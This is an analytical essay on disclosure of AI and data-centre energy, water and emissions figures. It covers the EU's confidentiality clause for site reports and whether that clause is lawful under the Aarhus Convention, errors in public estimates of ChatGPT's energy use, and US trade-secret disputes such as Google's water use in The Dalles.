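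The Commission's regulation classifies each site's data as confidential because the figures affect "the commercial interests of operators and owners". The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, also lets governments withhold information to protect national defence or public security, but Landmark Chambers notes that the Commission has not relied on that ground. Schmidt and Joyner's sources say the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if the figures became public.

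The Commission's choice of legal ground doesn't prove that it rejected Microsoft's security argument, because it may have thought one ground was enough. But it didn't separate figures that pose a security risk from harmless ones, and the regulation protects a site's floor area as much as its bandwidth.

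## What is lost when the figures are withheld?

When developers don't publish energy figures, others estimate them, and the most widely repeated estimate for ChatGPT was about ten times too high by 2025. Missing data also make it harder to plan the electricity grid, challenge a polluting site or choose an efficient model. But each of these purposes needs a different figure, and some can be served without publishing it.

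### Who needs which figure

| Who | What they have to decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Grid planners and regulators | How much to build, and who pays | Each large site's peak demand now and in future |
| Residents | Whether to support or oppose a site | The site's electricity use, water use and exhaust |
| Corporate customers | How to count their own emissions | Energy and location-based emissions per unit of service |
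| Investors | How exposed a company is to power prices and climate rules | Audited totals for the whole company |
| Researchers | How to forecast demand | Energy use, together with the chips and how heavily they work |
| Users | Which model to use | Energy for the same task on different models |

People who live near a data centre breathe its exhaust and share its water supply and power lines. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers working for TIME found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, near the Colossus 1 site in Memphis after gas turbines were installed there. Neighbours couldn't have foreseen this from a company-wide carbon total, because two turbines can emit the same amount of carbon dioxide and very different amounts of nitrogen dioxide, depending on their pollution controls. In Virginia, which has more than 300 data centres,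 Brookings describes residents fighting further expansion over electricity bills, water and diesel fumes. They need projections before officials approve a site, so a company's report on the previous year comes too late.

Companies that buy AI services need figures for their own Scope 3 accounts. Luccioni and colleagues argue that unmeasured emissions from AI undermine these companies' climate pledges, and advise them to demand environmental data in their contracts. A business whose staff send 10 million chatbot messages a year would count 3.4 MWh using OpenAI's average of 0.34 watt-hours per message, or 30 MWh using the older estimate of 3 watt-hours. Even the higher figure is only about as much electricity as three American homes use in a year. The missing figures matter more to a buyer that runs AI agents, because agents read longer inputs and produce longer outputs, so a chatbot average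 doesn't apply to them.

Investors need company totals that they can compare and trust, and have less use for figures on single queries or sites. Brookings cites MIT research in which companies that hired independent auditors cut their emissions by 7.5% a year. The audits may not have caused the cuts, since companies that already plan to reduce emissions may be more willing to pay for an audit.

### Planning the grid

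Few data centre operators publish meter readings, so when Congress asked the US Department of Energy for an updated estimate of data centres' electricity use, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built one from equipment sales. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many servers of each type were in use, multiplies by their average power, and adds storage, networks and cooling. For 2028, the researchers could give only a range of 325 to 580 terawatt-hours, or 6.7 to 12% of US electricity.

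The team wrote that the lack of data "significantly limits the analysis". Very few companies reported their data centres' actual electricity use, and virtually none said what equipment used it or for what kind of work. The team noted that companies often consider such details proprietary, and suggested pooling anonymised data. MIT Technology Review was harsher in a summary quoted by FlowingData, calling the disclosures "simply not enough to make reasonable projections". The team did make projections, but the top of its range was nearly 80% above the bottom. It also complained that details of on-site generation, power contracts and carbon credits were missing, and then made its sharpest criticism, that data centres are growing with little thought for how to fit them into the grid.

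*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update published in June, estimates that US data centres will use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, but this figure depends heavily on assumptions about missing operating data. The 2024 report had assumed that AI servers answering requests worked at 40% of their maximum on average. Industry experts said this was too high, so the team now assumes 20% by 2030, but it still has no verifiable data. Experts also disagreed about how much power idle AI servers draw, suggesting figures from 20 to 50% of the rated maximum. If the average workload and idle power were both 30% instead of 20%, the estimate for 2030 would rise to 782 terawatt-hours. The increase is about 70% of what all US data centres used in 2024, and it comes from two quantities that operators could measure today.

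Meter readings wouldn't remove all the uncertainty in energy forecasts. Smith and colleagues' full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, partly because it is unclear how many chips companies will buy and how long the chips will last. A 15% cut in forecast chip shipments lowers the estimate to 578 terawatt-hours.

Grid planners also need to know peak demand, which yearly energy use doesn't show. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use half their grid connection capacity on average, which implies 148 GW of connections in 2030. If they used 60%, the same energy use would require only 123 GW. In the scenario with busier servers, energy use rises by a fifth but the required capacity stays the same, because the equipment is the same.

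Mistakes in these forecasts can cost other customers money. Shehabi and colleagues warn that if a utility builds for data centres that never arrive, households may have to pay for the unused lines and power stations. This may already be happening. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame flawed forecasts rather than actual demand.

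None of this requires publishing every site's figures, because a utility already meters its customers and can ask for their plans in confidence. But publication would help outside researchers check the forecasts and help consumer groups object when a utility wants to charge consumers for new power lines.

### The 3 watt-hour claim

The best-documented error concerns the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. The claim began with a remark about money in Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), an article about the expense of adding chatbots to search engines. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

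That October, in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, Alex de Vries-Gao (then publishing as de Vries, 2023) multiplied Hennessy's ratio by 0.3 watt-hours, Google's own figure for a search, and got about 3 watt-hours for a chatbot's answer. The calculation works only if electricity makes up the same share of the cost of a chatbot's answer as it does of a search. Luccioni and colleagues add that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and that Google's figure dated from 2009, when search engines worked very differently.

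De Vries compared the result with an estimate from SemiAnalysis' *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, which had modelled the cost of running ChatGPT and calculated that it needed 3,617 servers. At 6.5 kilowatts each, these would use 564 MWh a day, or 2.9 watt-hours for each of 195 million daily requests. The server count was also a guess, so the close match made the figure look better supported than it was. Epoch AI points out that the count assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, four times the length Epoch AI used in its own deliberately high estimate. De Vries had presented 2.9 watt-hours as a maximum, warned against extreme forecasts and suggested that regulators consider disclosure rules.

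The estimate of 3 watt-hours may have been reasonable for early 2023, since Google's median prompt still used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. By 2025, however, it was far too high for a typical query. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues put the median at 0.31 watt-hours and concluded that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. Microsoft sells AI services and benefits from low estimates, but Epoch AI's and Altman's estimates were similar.

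Journalists kept using the old figure. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 articles that a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" returned in April 2025, two months before Altman published his average. They found that 53% gave 3 watt-hours as the figure or said a query used ten times as much energy as a search. Another 22% gave other precise numbers, which the team suspects came from the same source. Only 5% called for transparency or caution. One search isn't a representative sample of the news, but it shows what a curious reader would have found.

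Errors can also make AI look cleaner than it is. In 2019 researchers estimated that an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a model design would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Journalists took this as typical of training an AI model. The estimate was far too high for most models at the time, but Meta's later figure for training the Llama 3.1 models was 40 times as high.

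Official figures haven't ended the confusion. In July 2025 Brookings reported Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours in the same article as the claim that ChatGPT uses nearly ten times as much electricity as a Google search. According to VideoAge International, the AI search engine Perplexity was still giving a figure of 2.9 watt-hours after Google and OpenAI had published theirs. Journalists don't always use a developer's number even when there is one. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, the blogger hauntsaninja criticises a Washington Post figure that was 175 times an estimate in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

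Figures also go out of date. Fast Company's *How much energy does AI really use?* (2025) cites an outside estimate of up to 40 watt-hours per prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after Altman's post. Readers couldn't use Altman's earlier average to confirm or refute that estimate. To prevent such guesses, a developer would have to publish new figures with each major model.

### Do users act on energy figures?

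Supporters of disclosure often argue that it would lead users to choose efficient models and so reward developers for saving energy. Michael Vandenbergh, Ethan Thorpe and Jonathan Gilligan of Vanderbilt University make this case in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency*. They also compared four online calculators that estimate AI's energy use. For the same model, the highest estimate was 58 times the lowest, so the calculators are little help to anyone choosing between models.

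Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested whether people would use energy information if they had it. They recruited 365 people in the UK through an online platform and asked them to choose between two fictional language models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. A control group of 192 people saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw energy grades modelled on the EU's A-to-G label for appliances, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model. Only 4.7% of the control group chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who saw the grades. The effect was stronger among people with greener attitudes.

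The participants then used the model they had chosen. Both models were GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, so any difference in ratings came from the people and their expectations. Among those who had seen the grades, people who chose the efficient model were less satisfied than those who chose the other one (a median score of 5.33 versus 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 versus 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. The energy grade may not have caused it, because the efficient model also had fewer stars, and the people who chose it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

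Klesel and Messer also expected that people who made the green choice might then feel free to use the model more. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest difference.

The change in choices was large for this kind of intervention. Telling households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' typically cuts it by about 2%. But the experiment was a single session of about ten minutes, and nothing important depended on the answers. In real use, an efficient model may do the job less well, because smaller language models often give worse answers. An LED bulb, by contrast, gives the same light as an old-fashioned bulb for about a seventh of the power. Even in the experiment, about 61% of the people who saw the grades chose the model with an F.

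The results support publishing comparisons between models, but they don't show that labels would reduce AI's total energy use. Developers may be able to save more energy by making a small model the default or by sending each question to the smallest model that can handle it. Klesel and Messer suggest both, and a developer could do either without publishing figures.

### The companies' case

Companies can fairly object that a single number is misleading. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning requests use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. If 90 of every 100 requests used 0.31 watt-hours each and the other ten, with long reasoning, used 3.91 each, the median would be 0.31. The total would be 67 watt-hours, but a grid planner who multiplied the median by 100 would expect only 31 and miss more than half of the demand. This is a better reason to publish separate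 figures for different kinds of request than to publish nothing.

Companies also point out that energy per query is small and falling. Google's Amin Vahdat and Jeff Dean, quoted in InsideHook's *Google Clarified How Much Energy AI Requests Require*, say a median prompt uses less energy than nine seconds of television. After Google published its figures, Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) again concluded that chatbots account for a small part of most people's energy use. Ostrovsky estimates that an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

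These comparisons should reassure someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot a question, but they don't help a grid planner, because total demand can rise even as each query uses less energy. Smith and colleagues expect US data centres' electricity use to grow by 29% in 2026. Outsiders also know about Google's improvement only because Google disclosed it.

Some companies respond that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. Luccioni and colleagues traced a common version of this claim, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%, to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group. The firm based the estimate on its experience with clients and didn't show detailed calculations. Without energy data from developers, nobody can properly compare such savings with AI's own emissions.

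Companies that disclose early also attract criticism that rivals avoid by publishing nothing. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed Altman's figure as "a real number" and then discussed what it left out. Google published far more detail and faced objections about water, market-based emissions and its definition of a prompt. A company that publishes nothing gives critics no method to examine, but it may still be harmed by exaggerated guesses. Epoch AI argues that public confusion isn't in developers' interests. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first.

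### Food labels and energy figures

Luccioni and colleagues answer the competitive argument by noting that food companies list their ingredients and healthcare companies disclose side effects and prices, yet both industries are still competitive. These examples show that companies can compete under disclosure rules, but whether disclosing energy figures would be equally harmless depends on what rivals could learn from them.

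An energy figure is more like a calorie count than an ingredient list. Energy per query combines the effects of the model, the answer's length and the hardware in a single number, which many different combinations could produce, just as many recipes could have the same calorie count. An ingredient list reveals more in one respect, because it names what is in the product, usually in order of weight, although it leaves out the method and most of the exact quantities. The equivalent for a language model would be a description of its training data and design.

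But a food company learns little from a rival's label that it couldn't find out by buying the biscuits and analysing them in a laboratory. An AI developer can question a rival's closed model but can't meter the servers that run it. Energy per answer also helps a rival estimate how much chip time each answer takes, whereas a calorie count reveals almost nothing about what a biscuit costs to make. Even the energy labels on appliances, which the EU introduced in 1994, don't reveal hidden costs, because anyone can plug a rival's fridge into a meter.

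The comparison works better for grades than for exact figures. A grade from A to G covers a range of energy use, so a rival would learn less about costs from it than from a figure in watt-hours. Grades were also enough to change many people's choices in Klesel and Messer's experiment. But they would be no use to a grid planner or to someone living next to a gas turbine.

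## Why are the EU's reports on individual data centres secret, and is that lawful?

Large data centres in the EU must report their energy and water use every year, so the EU already has many of the figures that residents and researchers lack. But the public sees only national and EU totals, because a 2024 regulation requires officials to keep each site's figures secret. The secrecy clause closely follows a proposal from Microsoft and the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE. This blanket rule probably breaches the Aarhus Convention, the treaty on access to environmental information, although the EU's courts have not yet ruled on it. Officials might still be able to withhold some figures lawfully if they weighed each request separately.

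### From publication to secrecy

The EU adopted its current Energy Efficiency Directive in September 2023. Article 12 requires member states to make data-centre owners and operators publish information about their sites, including energy consumption, water use, temperature settings, reuse of waste heat and use of renewable energy. The reporting rules cover sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Operators don't have to publish anything that EU or national law protects as a trade secret. The directive also required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to build a database of these figures and publish them in aggregated form.

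The European Commission then had to work out the details in a delegated regulation, a law it writes itself under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the member states. It opened a first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), for comment on 11 December 2023. Under the draft, the public would get totals for each country and for the EU, while officials could see the figures for each site. But the draft did not stop a journalist or a competitor from requesting a site's figures under the EU's access laws. Officials would have had to judge each request on its merits.

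In its submission, which Landmark Chambers quotes, Microsoft warned that the Commission might release confidential data in response to requests from "competitors and NGOs". According to Schmidt and Joyner, Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE each proposed the same new article to prevent this. The Commission included it almost word for word in the regulation it adopted in March 2024.

That text is now Article 5(5). It requires the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classifies the figures as commercially confidential under both the law people use to request documents from EU institutions and the law they use to request environmental information from national authorities.

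The European Commission reasoned in the regulation's preamble that the directive forbids publishing trade secrets and calls for an aggregated public database. Neither point requires complete secrecy. A site's floor area or water use might not be a trade secret, and a duty to publish totals doesn't determine what officials may release when someone requests more detail.

Article 5(5) applies only to officials. The Commission wrote in the preamble that operators should publish a separate set of figures for every data centre. Microsoft did this in its Austrian filing and chose which figures to mark as confidential. Operators therefore decide first which of their figures are trade secrets, and officials who hold the full set can't release what the operators leave out.

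### Microsoft's commercial argument

Microsoft argued that figures for electricity use and data traffic would show competitors "where to focus their capital expenditure". Both rise with demand, so "higher numbers will show hotter market". For example, if data centres around Milan used far more electricity than a year earlier, a rival might conclude that the area needed another data centre.

This reasoning makes sense for data centres that serve nearby businesses. It is weaker for AI, because a developer can train a model wherever it finds cheap power and a grid connection. Microsoft's data centres in Boydton use a huge amount of electricity, but that doesn't mean the town's residents want more computing.

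Microsoft has since published much of the information it had warned against disclosing. Its July 2026 table gives figures by area, which is how a competitor looking for markets with strong demand would want them. Microsoft evidently thought it could bear the risk, though a small operator with a single site may have more to lose.

Rivals can also make their own estimates. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a year-long project that estimated the energy use, water use and emissions of thousands of individual European sites. The team combined commercial data, operators' declarations, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. A company choosing where to build could do the same, though it would still learn something from the official figures, mainly how busy each site is.

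Operators of colocation data centres, which rent space to other companies, have a better commercial argument. If one customer occupies the whole building, the building's electricity use reveals the customer's. If the building is half empty, a published figure could help customers bargain for lower rent. The regulation lets these operators collect customers' figures through an anonymous internal system, which shows that the Commission recognised that customers might want anonymity. DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* names confidentiality and commercial sensitivity as the most notable difficulty that the reporting rules have caused.

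This argument supports secrecy only at some sites, because it is strong for a building with one tenant but weak for one with 200. It also doesn't explain why officials should hide a site's floor area or cooling temperature.

### The Commission's account

The Commission denies copying the clause. "We reject the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying," its spokeswoman Anna-Kaisa Itkonen said in AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An anonymous official said that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and adopted a text reflecting them.

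The December draft partly supports the Commission, which had planned from the start to publish only totals. But the draft did not bar access requests. Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE asked for that ban to be added, and the near-identical wording is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Others may have wanted the same thing. In the memorandum attached to the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), the European Commission mentions more than a hundred submissions and two meetings with national experts. It says it changed the draft in response to both governments and stakeholders, but doesn't say who prompted which change. Landmark Chambers points out that the Commission refused other changes that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE had proposed. For instance, the Commission kept the bandwidth and traffic figures despite DIGITALEUROPE's objections.

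### How many data centres report?

Only about 770 data centres, 36% of those legally required to report, had done so by April 2026, and the Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. Such low compliance is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reported fear that publication would make operators stop reporting.

The project that Schmidt and Joyner describe in *Revealed* examined about 2,900 data centres, but about 800 of those are only planned. Counting them would make the reporting rate look closer to a quarter. Without them, roughly 2,100 remain, which matches the number of eligible sites implied by the 36%. The match may be partly luck, because the project covered 32 countries, at least five of them outside the EU, and may have included sites too small to report.

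The gap may be larger for electricity. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a Commission figure of 20.7 terawatt-hours for Europe's data centres in 2025, about as much as Croatia uses. Yet the Commission had estimated that the EU's data centres used 76.8 terawatt-hours in 2018. The lower figure presumably covers only the sites that reported. If those were 36% of eligible sites, and the rest used as much on average, the total would be about 57 terawatt-hours. Small sites that don't have to report and unusually large sites that failed to report could both account for some of the remaining difference. Ireland, which has one of Europe's biggest clusters of data centres, missed the first two reporting rounds, according to The Journal Investigates.

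The incomplete data also make growth hard to measure. Stanciuc reports that electricity use grew by 26% and water use by 52%, but the totals would rise if more sites reported, even if no site used more.

Secrecy has therefore not produced good reporting. The reporting rate might have been lower without it, but secrecy doesn't stop governments from missing the deadline. The fear of losing data is also not a strong legal argument, because the Aarhus Convention's separate exception for information that companies supply voluntarily doesn't cover information they are legally required to supply.

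### The legal test

The Aarhus Convention, which the EU joined in 2005, requires authorities to release environmental information on request unless an exception applies. Landmark Chambers thinks the data-centre figures almost certainly count as environmental information, so the dispute is mainly about the exception for commercial secrets.

To use this exception, an official must show that the law protects the information's confidentiality, that this protection serves a legitimate economic interest, and that disclosure would harm that interest. The official must also interpret the exception narrowly and weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. The compliance committee, which examines complaints against the convention's members, has held that officials must disclose the information if the harm is relatively small and the public interest is significant.

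Suppose residents of a dry region ask an official how much water a data centre uses, and the operator objects that a rival could learn from the figure how it cools its servers. If satellite images already showed the cooling equipment, the harm would be small and the official would probably have to release the figure. The operator would have a better case for withholding the monthly electricity use of a building with one tenant.

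Officials must do this weighing separately for each request. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 2010 in *Stichting Natuur en Milieu* (C-266/09), a case about pesticide residues on lettuce. A Dutch court had asked whether legislators could do the weighing once, in a general rule. The Court said no, though legislators could set criteria to guide officials. (Landmark Chambers quotes the judgment but calls it *Commission v Netherlands*.)

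The compliance committee took the same approach in a case about Slovakia, whose nuclear regulator had listed types of sensitive information that officials could never release. The committee found that Slovakia had breached the convention because the list made whole categories of environmental information unconditionally confidential. Nuclear safety is a stronger reason for secrecy than competition between data centres, so Article 5(5) should be at least as hard to defend.

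The Commission could reply that Article 5(5) establishes only that the figures are commercially sensitive. Both access laws cited in the article require officials to consider the public interest, so they could still judge each request individually. The clause might be lawful on that reading, but the Commission hasn't applied it that way. In early 2025, a senior official emailed national authorities to stress that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all figures for individual sites. The Commission also relied on Article 5(5) in answering an earlier request from Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam.

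The Commission could also point out that EU judges sometimes let it presume that a whole class of documents is confidential. In *LPN and Finland v Commission* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted this presumption for files on suspected breaches of EU law by member states. But the Court wanted to protect investigations that were still under way, and it let applicants argue that the presumption didn't apply to a particular document. Article 5(5) has no time limit and gives applicants no such opportunity.

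Another weakness is that the clause is in a delegated regulation, which ranks below the access laws adopted by Parliament and the Council. Papaevangelou reminded the Commission of the "hierarchy of norms", the principle that a lower-ranking rule can't override a higher one. The Commission could answer that the 2023 directive has the same rank as the access laws and also protects trade secrets, but that would justify secrecy only for figures that really are trade secrets.

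Ten legal scholars told the journalists Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the compliance committee and could not recall a comparable case. The journalists chose which scholars to ask, but Landmark Chambers reached a similar conclusion. Contributors to its Aarhus blog include a barrister who has represented the UK government before the committee.

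### Is electricity use information on emissions?

The law makes it harder to withhold information on emissions. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains that, for documents the Commission holds, the public interest in such information overrides commercial interests. National authorities can't withhold it on commercial grounds either. If a data centre's electricity use counted as information on emissions, the operator's commercial interests could not justify keeping it secret, however much disclosure harmed them.

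The leading judgment is *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland and PAN Europe* (C-673/13 P, 2016), which concerned a document about the weedkiller glyphosate. The Court held that "emissions" include substances that people release when they use a product, such as a pesticide. It rejected the Commission's argument that the word meant releases from industrial installations such as factories and power stations. It also held that information about emissions includes information that lets the public check whether an official assessment of emissions is correct.

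Papaevangelou relied on this broad interpretation, but the Court also limited it. The Court overturned a lower court's ruling that a sufficiently direct link to emissions was enough by itself, reasoning that the commercial exception would then protect very little.

Data centre operators separately report the electricity from their backup generators. This is the reported energy figure most closely connected to emissions, because the generators burn fuel and release exhaust at the site. Fuel for on-site gas turbines is just as closely connected.

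Grid electricity is harder to classify, because the emissions come from power stations elsewhere and the amount depends on the grid. The Commission could therefore argue that electricity use is merely linked to emissions. A requester could answer that average emissions figures for grids are public, so anyone who wants to estimate a site's emissions, or check a company's claims about them, lacks only the site's electricity use.

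A requester could also argue that a data centre's electricity use indicates its emissions, because EU law on industrial pollution counts releases of heat as emissions. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so a site's yearly use, minus any heat it supplies to other buildings, is close to the heat it releases into its surroundings. This argument appears to be untested, and a court might hesitate to extend a rule about pollution to warm air from a server hall.

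Water use is the least likely of these figures to count as information on emissions, because drawing water from a river or the mains isn't an emission. If someone requested water figures, officials would ordinarily have to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reasons for secrecy. Article 5(5) rules out that weighing too, so it is open to challenge even if none of these figures counts as information on emissions.

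### Requests and complaints

Over the past year, reporters working with Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, asked authorities in all 27 member states for everything that operators report under the directive, including energy use, waste heat, water and the refrigerants in cooling equipment. According to the newsroom's *Data Centre Silence* (2026), they also asked the Commission for a sample of its full dataset, and they describe the result of their requests as a "wall of silence".

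In February 2026, Papaevangelou made a narrower request for data on Greek sites, with the operators' names replaced by numbers, and cited Greece's extreme water shortages as a reason for public oversight. The Commission extended its deadline to April and then replied. Papaevangelou thanked it for a detailed response but wrote about deciding "whether to seek further action", which suggests that the reply did not settle the matter.

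Politicians took up the issue after Schmidt and Joyner published their investigation in April. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament, only about 5% of the total, wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, in May and asked her to "delete Microsoft's amendment".

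At the end of September, Lighthouse Reports took the dispute to the compliance committee. In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), it argues that the Commission has breached all three rights the convention guarantees: access to information, participation in environmental decisions and access to justice. It says residents can't participate meaningfully in decisions about data centres without knowing the centres' effects. The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible.

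A finding against the EU would put pressure on the Commission, but the committee can't strike down Article 5(5). Transparency International EU counts five cases in which the committee has found the EU in breach of the rules on access to justice and public participation, two of them still ongoing. The EU's courts can strike down the clause. If the Commission refuses a request, the applicant can argue before the EU's General Court that the clause is invalid. A national court hearing a similar case can refer the question to the Court of Justice.

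### Does the 2026 regulation keep the clause?

In March 2026 the European Commission drafted a new regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), to introduce public labels that grade data centres' efficiency from A to G. The draft rewrites Article 5(5) so that officials would still treat each site's figures as confidential, except for information on the label "in the form in which it appears on the label". The public could see a site's efficiency grade but not its total electricity use.

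The draft also drops the data-traffic figures, which some operators found hard to report and which the label doesn't need. Microsoft's commercial argument relied on both traffic and electricity use, so it would then apply only to electricity use.

The secrecy rule almost certainly survived in the final version. Joyner and Schmidt reported in May that the Commission intended to keep it largely intact. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) lists no change to confidentiality among the main differences between the March draft and the Commission's revised draft of July. The Commission published the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. Nine days later, Lighthouse Reports was still complaining that the scheme hid the actual figures for each site.

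Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine the regulation before it could take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). They can reject a delegated regulation but can't amend it, so members of Parliament who wanted to delete the secrecy clause would have had to block the labels as well. Rejection would also have left in force the 2024 version of Article 5(5), which has no exception for labels.

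## How has US law treated energy, water and emissions figures as trade secrets?

US law has no equivalent of the EU clause that makes every data centre's figures confidential. A company that wants to keep such a figure out of public records often has to argue that it is a trade secret, and the best-known attempt, over Google's water use in Oregon, failed. The largest recent case was about free speech, not trade secrets. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked a requirement to report those from their supply chains. AI developers that rent their computers may be able to classify most of their emissions as supply-chain emissions.

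### The test for a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and most state laws define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others don't know it. Competitors must also be unable to find it out easily by proper means, such as reading public records or studying a product they have bought. Almost any business information that meets these conditions can qualify, including a figure for electricity use.

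OpenAI has not published its electricity use for 2025. If it claimed the figure as a trade secret, it could probably meet the first requirement, provided its landlords had also agreed to keep their meter readings private.

OpenAI would have more trouble showing that rivals can't easily work out how much electricity it used in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reported the company's announcement that its computing capacity grew to about 1.9 gigawatts that year. If that was the year's average and the equipment ran at 50 to 80% of capacity, it used 8.3 to 13.3 terawatt-hours. If capacity instead rose steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, it used 5.5 to 8.8 terawatt-hours. Across both cases, a rival can estimate the total to within a factor of about 2.4 from one blog post.

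OpenAI could reply that the exact figure is still secret and that the difference between 5.5 and 13.3 terawatt-hours matters commercially, but it would have to explain how a competitor could use the exact figure. A company-wide total combines training, inference and idle machines at many sites, so it is hard to see which of a competitor's decisions it would change.

The trade secret claim would be stronger for monthly readings from a site with one tenant. Unlike permits and satellite images, these readings would show how busy the tenant's chips were. The Harvard study showed that outsiders struggle to estimate a site's consumption, so an operator could plausibly argue that its own readings are not easy to find out.

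### Google's water use in The Dalles

Google runs several data centres in The Dalles, a small city on the Columbia River. In 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter at *The Oregonian*, asked the city how much water they used. The city refused to release the records, calling them trade secrets. *The Oregonian* appealed to the county's district attorney, who concluded that the city had not shown that Google's water use was a trade secret and ordered it to release the records. The city then sued Rogoway and the newspaper to avoid doing so, according to *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyer represented the newspaper. *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) reports that Google contributed more than $100,000 to the lawsuit.

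The Dalles settled the public records lawsuit over Google's data centres in December 2022, after 13 months. The city agreed to release ten years of data and to publish Google's water use in future years, according to The Daily Astorian's *The Dalles settles public records lawsuit over Google's data centers*. The data centres used 233.3 million gallons in 2019, 279.8 million in 2020 and 355.1 million in 2021. Their use had nearly tripled in five years, to more than a quarter of the city's total.

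According to Courthouse News, the mayor, Richard Mays, said Google had worried that competitors would learn how it cools its servers. He said the city dropped the case because Google changed its mind. A water total gives only a rough clue to cooling. The 2021 total of about 1.34 billion litres would correspond to 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the company-wide ratio Google published in 2025. If the site's own ratio were between 0.5 and 2 litres, the electricity could be between 0.7 and 2.7 terawatt-hours. A rival that also knew the site's electricity use could calculate the ratio, but this would show only how much water evaporates per kilowatt-hour, not how the equipment works.

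Google doesn't appear to have reported any harm from the release. After the settlement, it said it would no longer claim site-level water use as a trade secret at any of its US data centres, according to *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*, also by the Reporters Committee. A company that expected serious damage would probably not have extended the concession to sites that nobody had sued over. But Google still treats the power use of individual sites as competitively sensitive, so its decision on water doesn't show that it would agree to disclose electricity use.

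The settlement also meant that no judge decided the question. The district attorney found that the city had failed to prove its case, so another company with better evidence could still succeed in keeping its figures secret. Even then, Oregon law requires officials to release a genuine trade secret if the public interest demands it in that particular case.

### Secrecy agreements with local governments

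Data centre developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. These agreements may cover the company's name and the site's expected demand for power and water. They help the company meet the first part of the trade-secret test because they are evidence that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

A confidentiality agreement can't turn an ordinary figure into a trade secret. A city that has promised confidentiality must still follow its state's public-records law, and a court can order it to release information that doesn't qualify for an exemption. But the agreement can delay disclosure until after the city has made its decision. The Dalles approved a water agreement with Google in November 2021, more than a year before residents learned how much water the company was already using.

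Lawmakers in several states, including Florida and Wisconsin, have proposed restricting these agreements for data centres. A ban would mainly help residents learn earlier that a project exists and who is behind it. The company could still claim that particular figures were trade secrets, so a state that wanted residents to see projected water and electricity use before a vote would do better to require publication of those figures.

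### Can a state force a company to reveal a trade secret?

Legislators can sometimes require companies to disclose figures they call trade secrets. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can be property. If the government promises confidentiality and then publishes the secret, it may owe the owner compensation. But a company that submits data knowing that the law allows publication usually has no claim to compensation.

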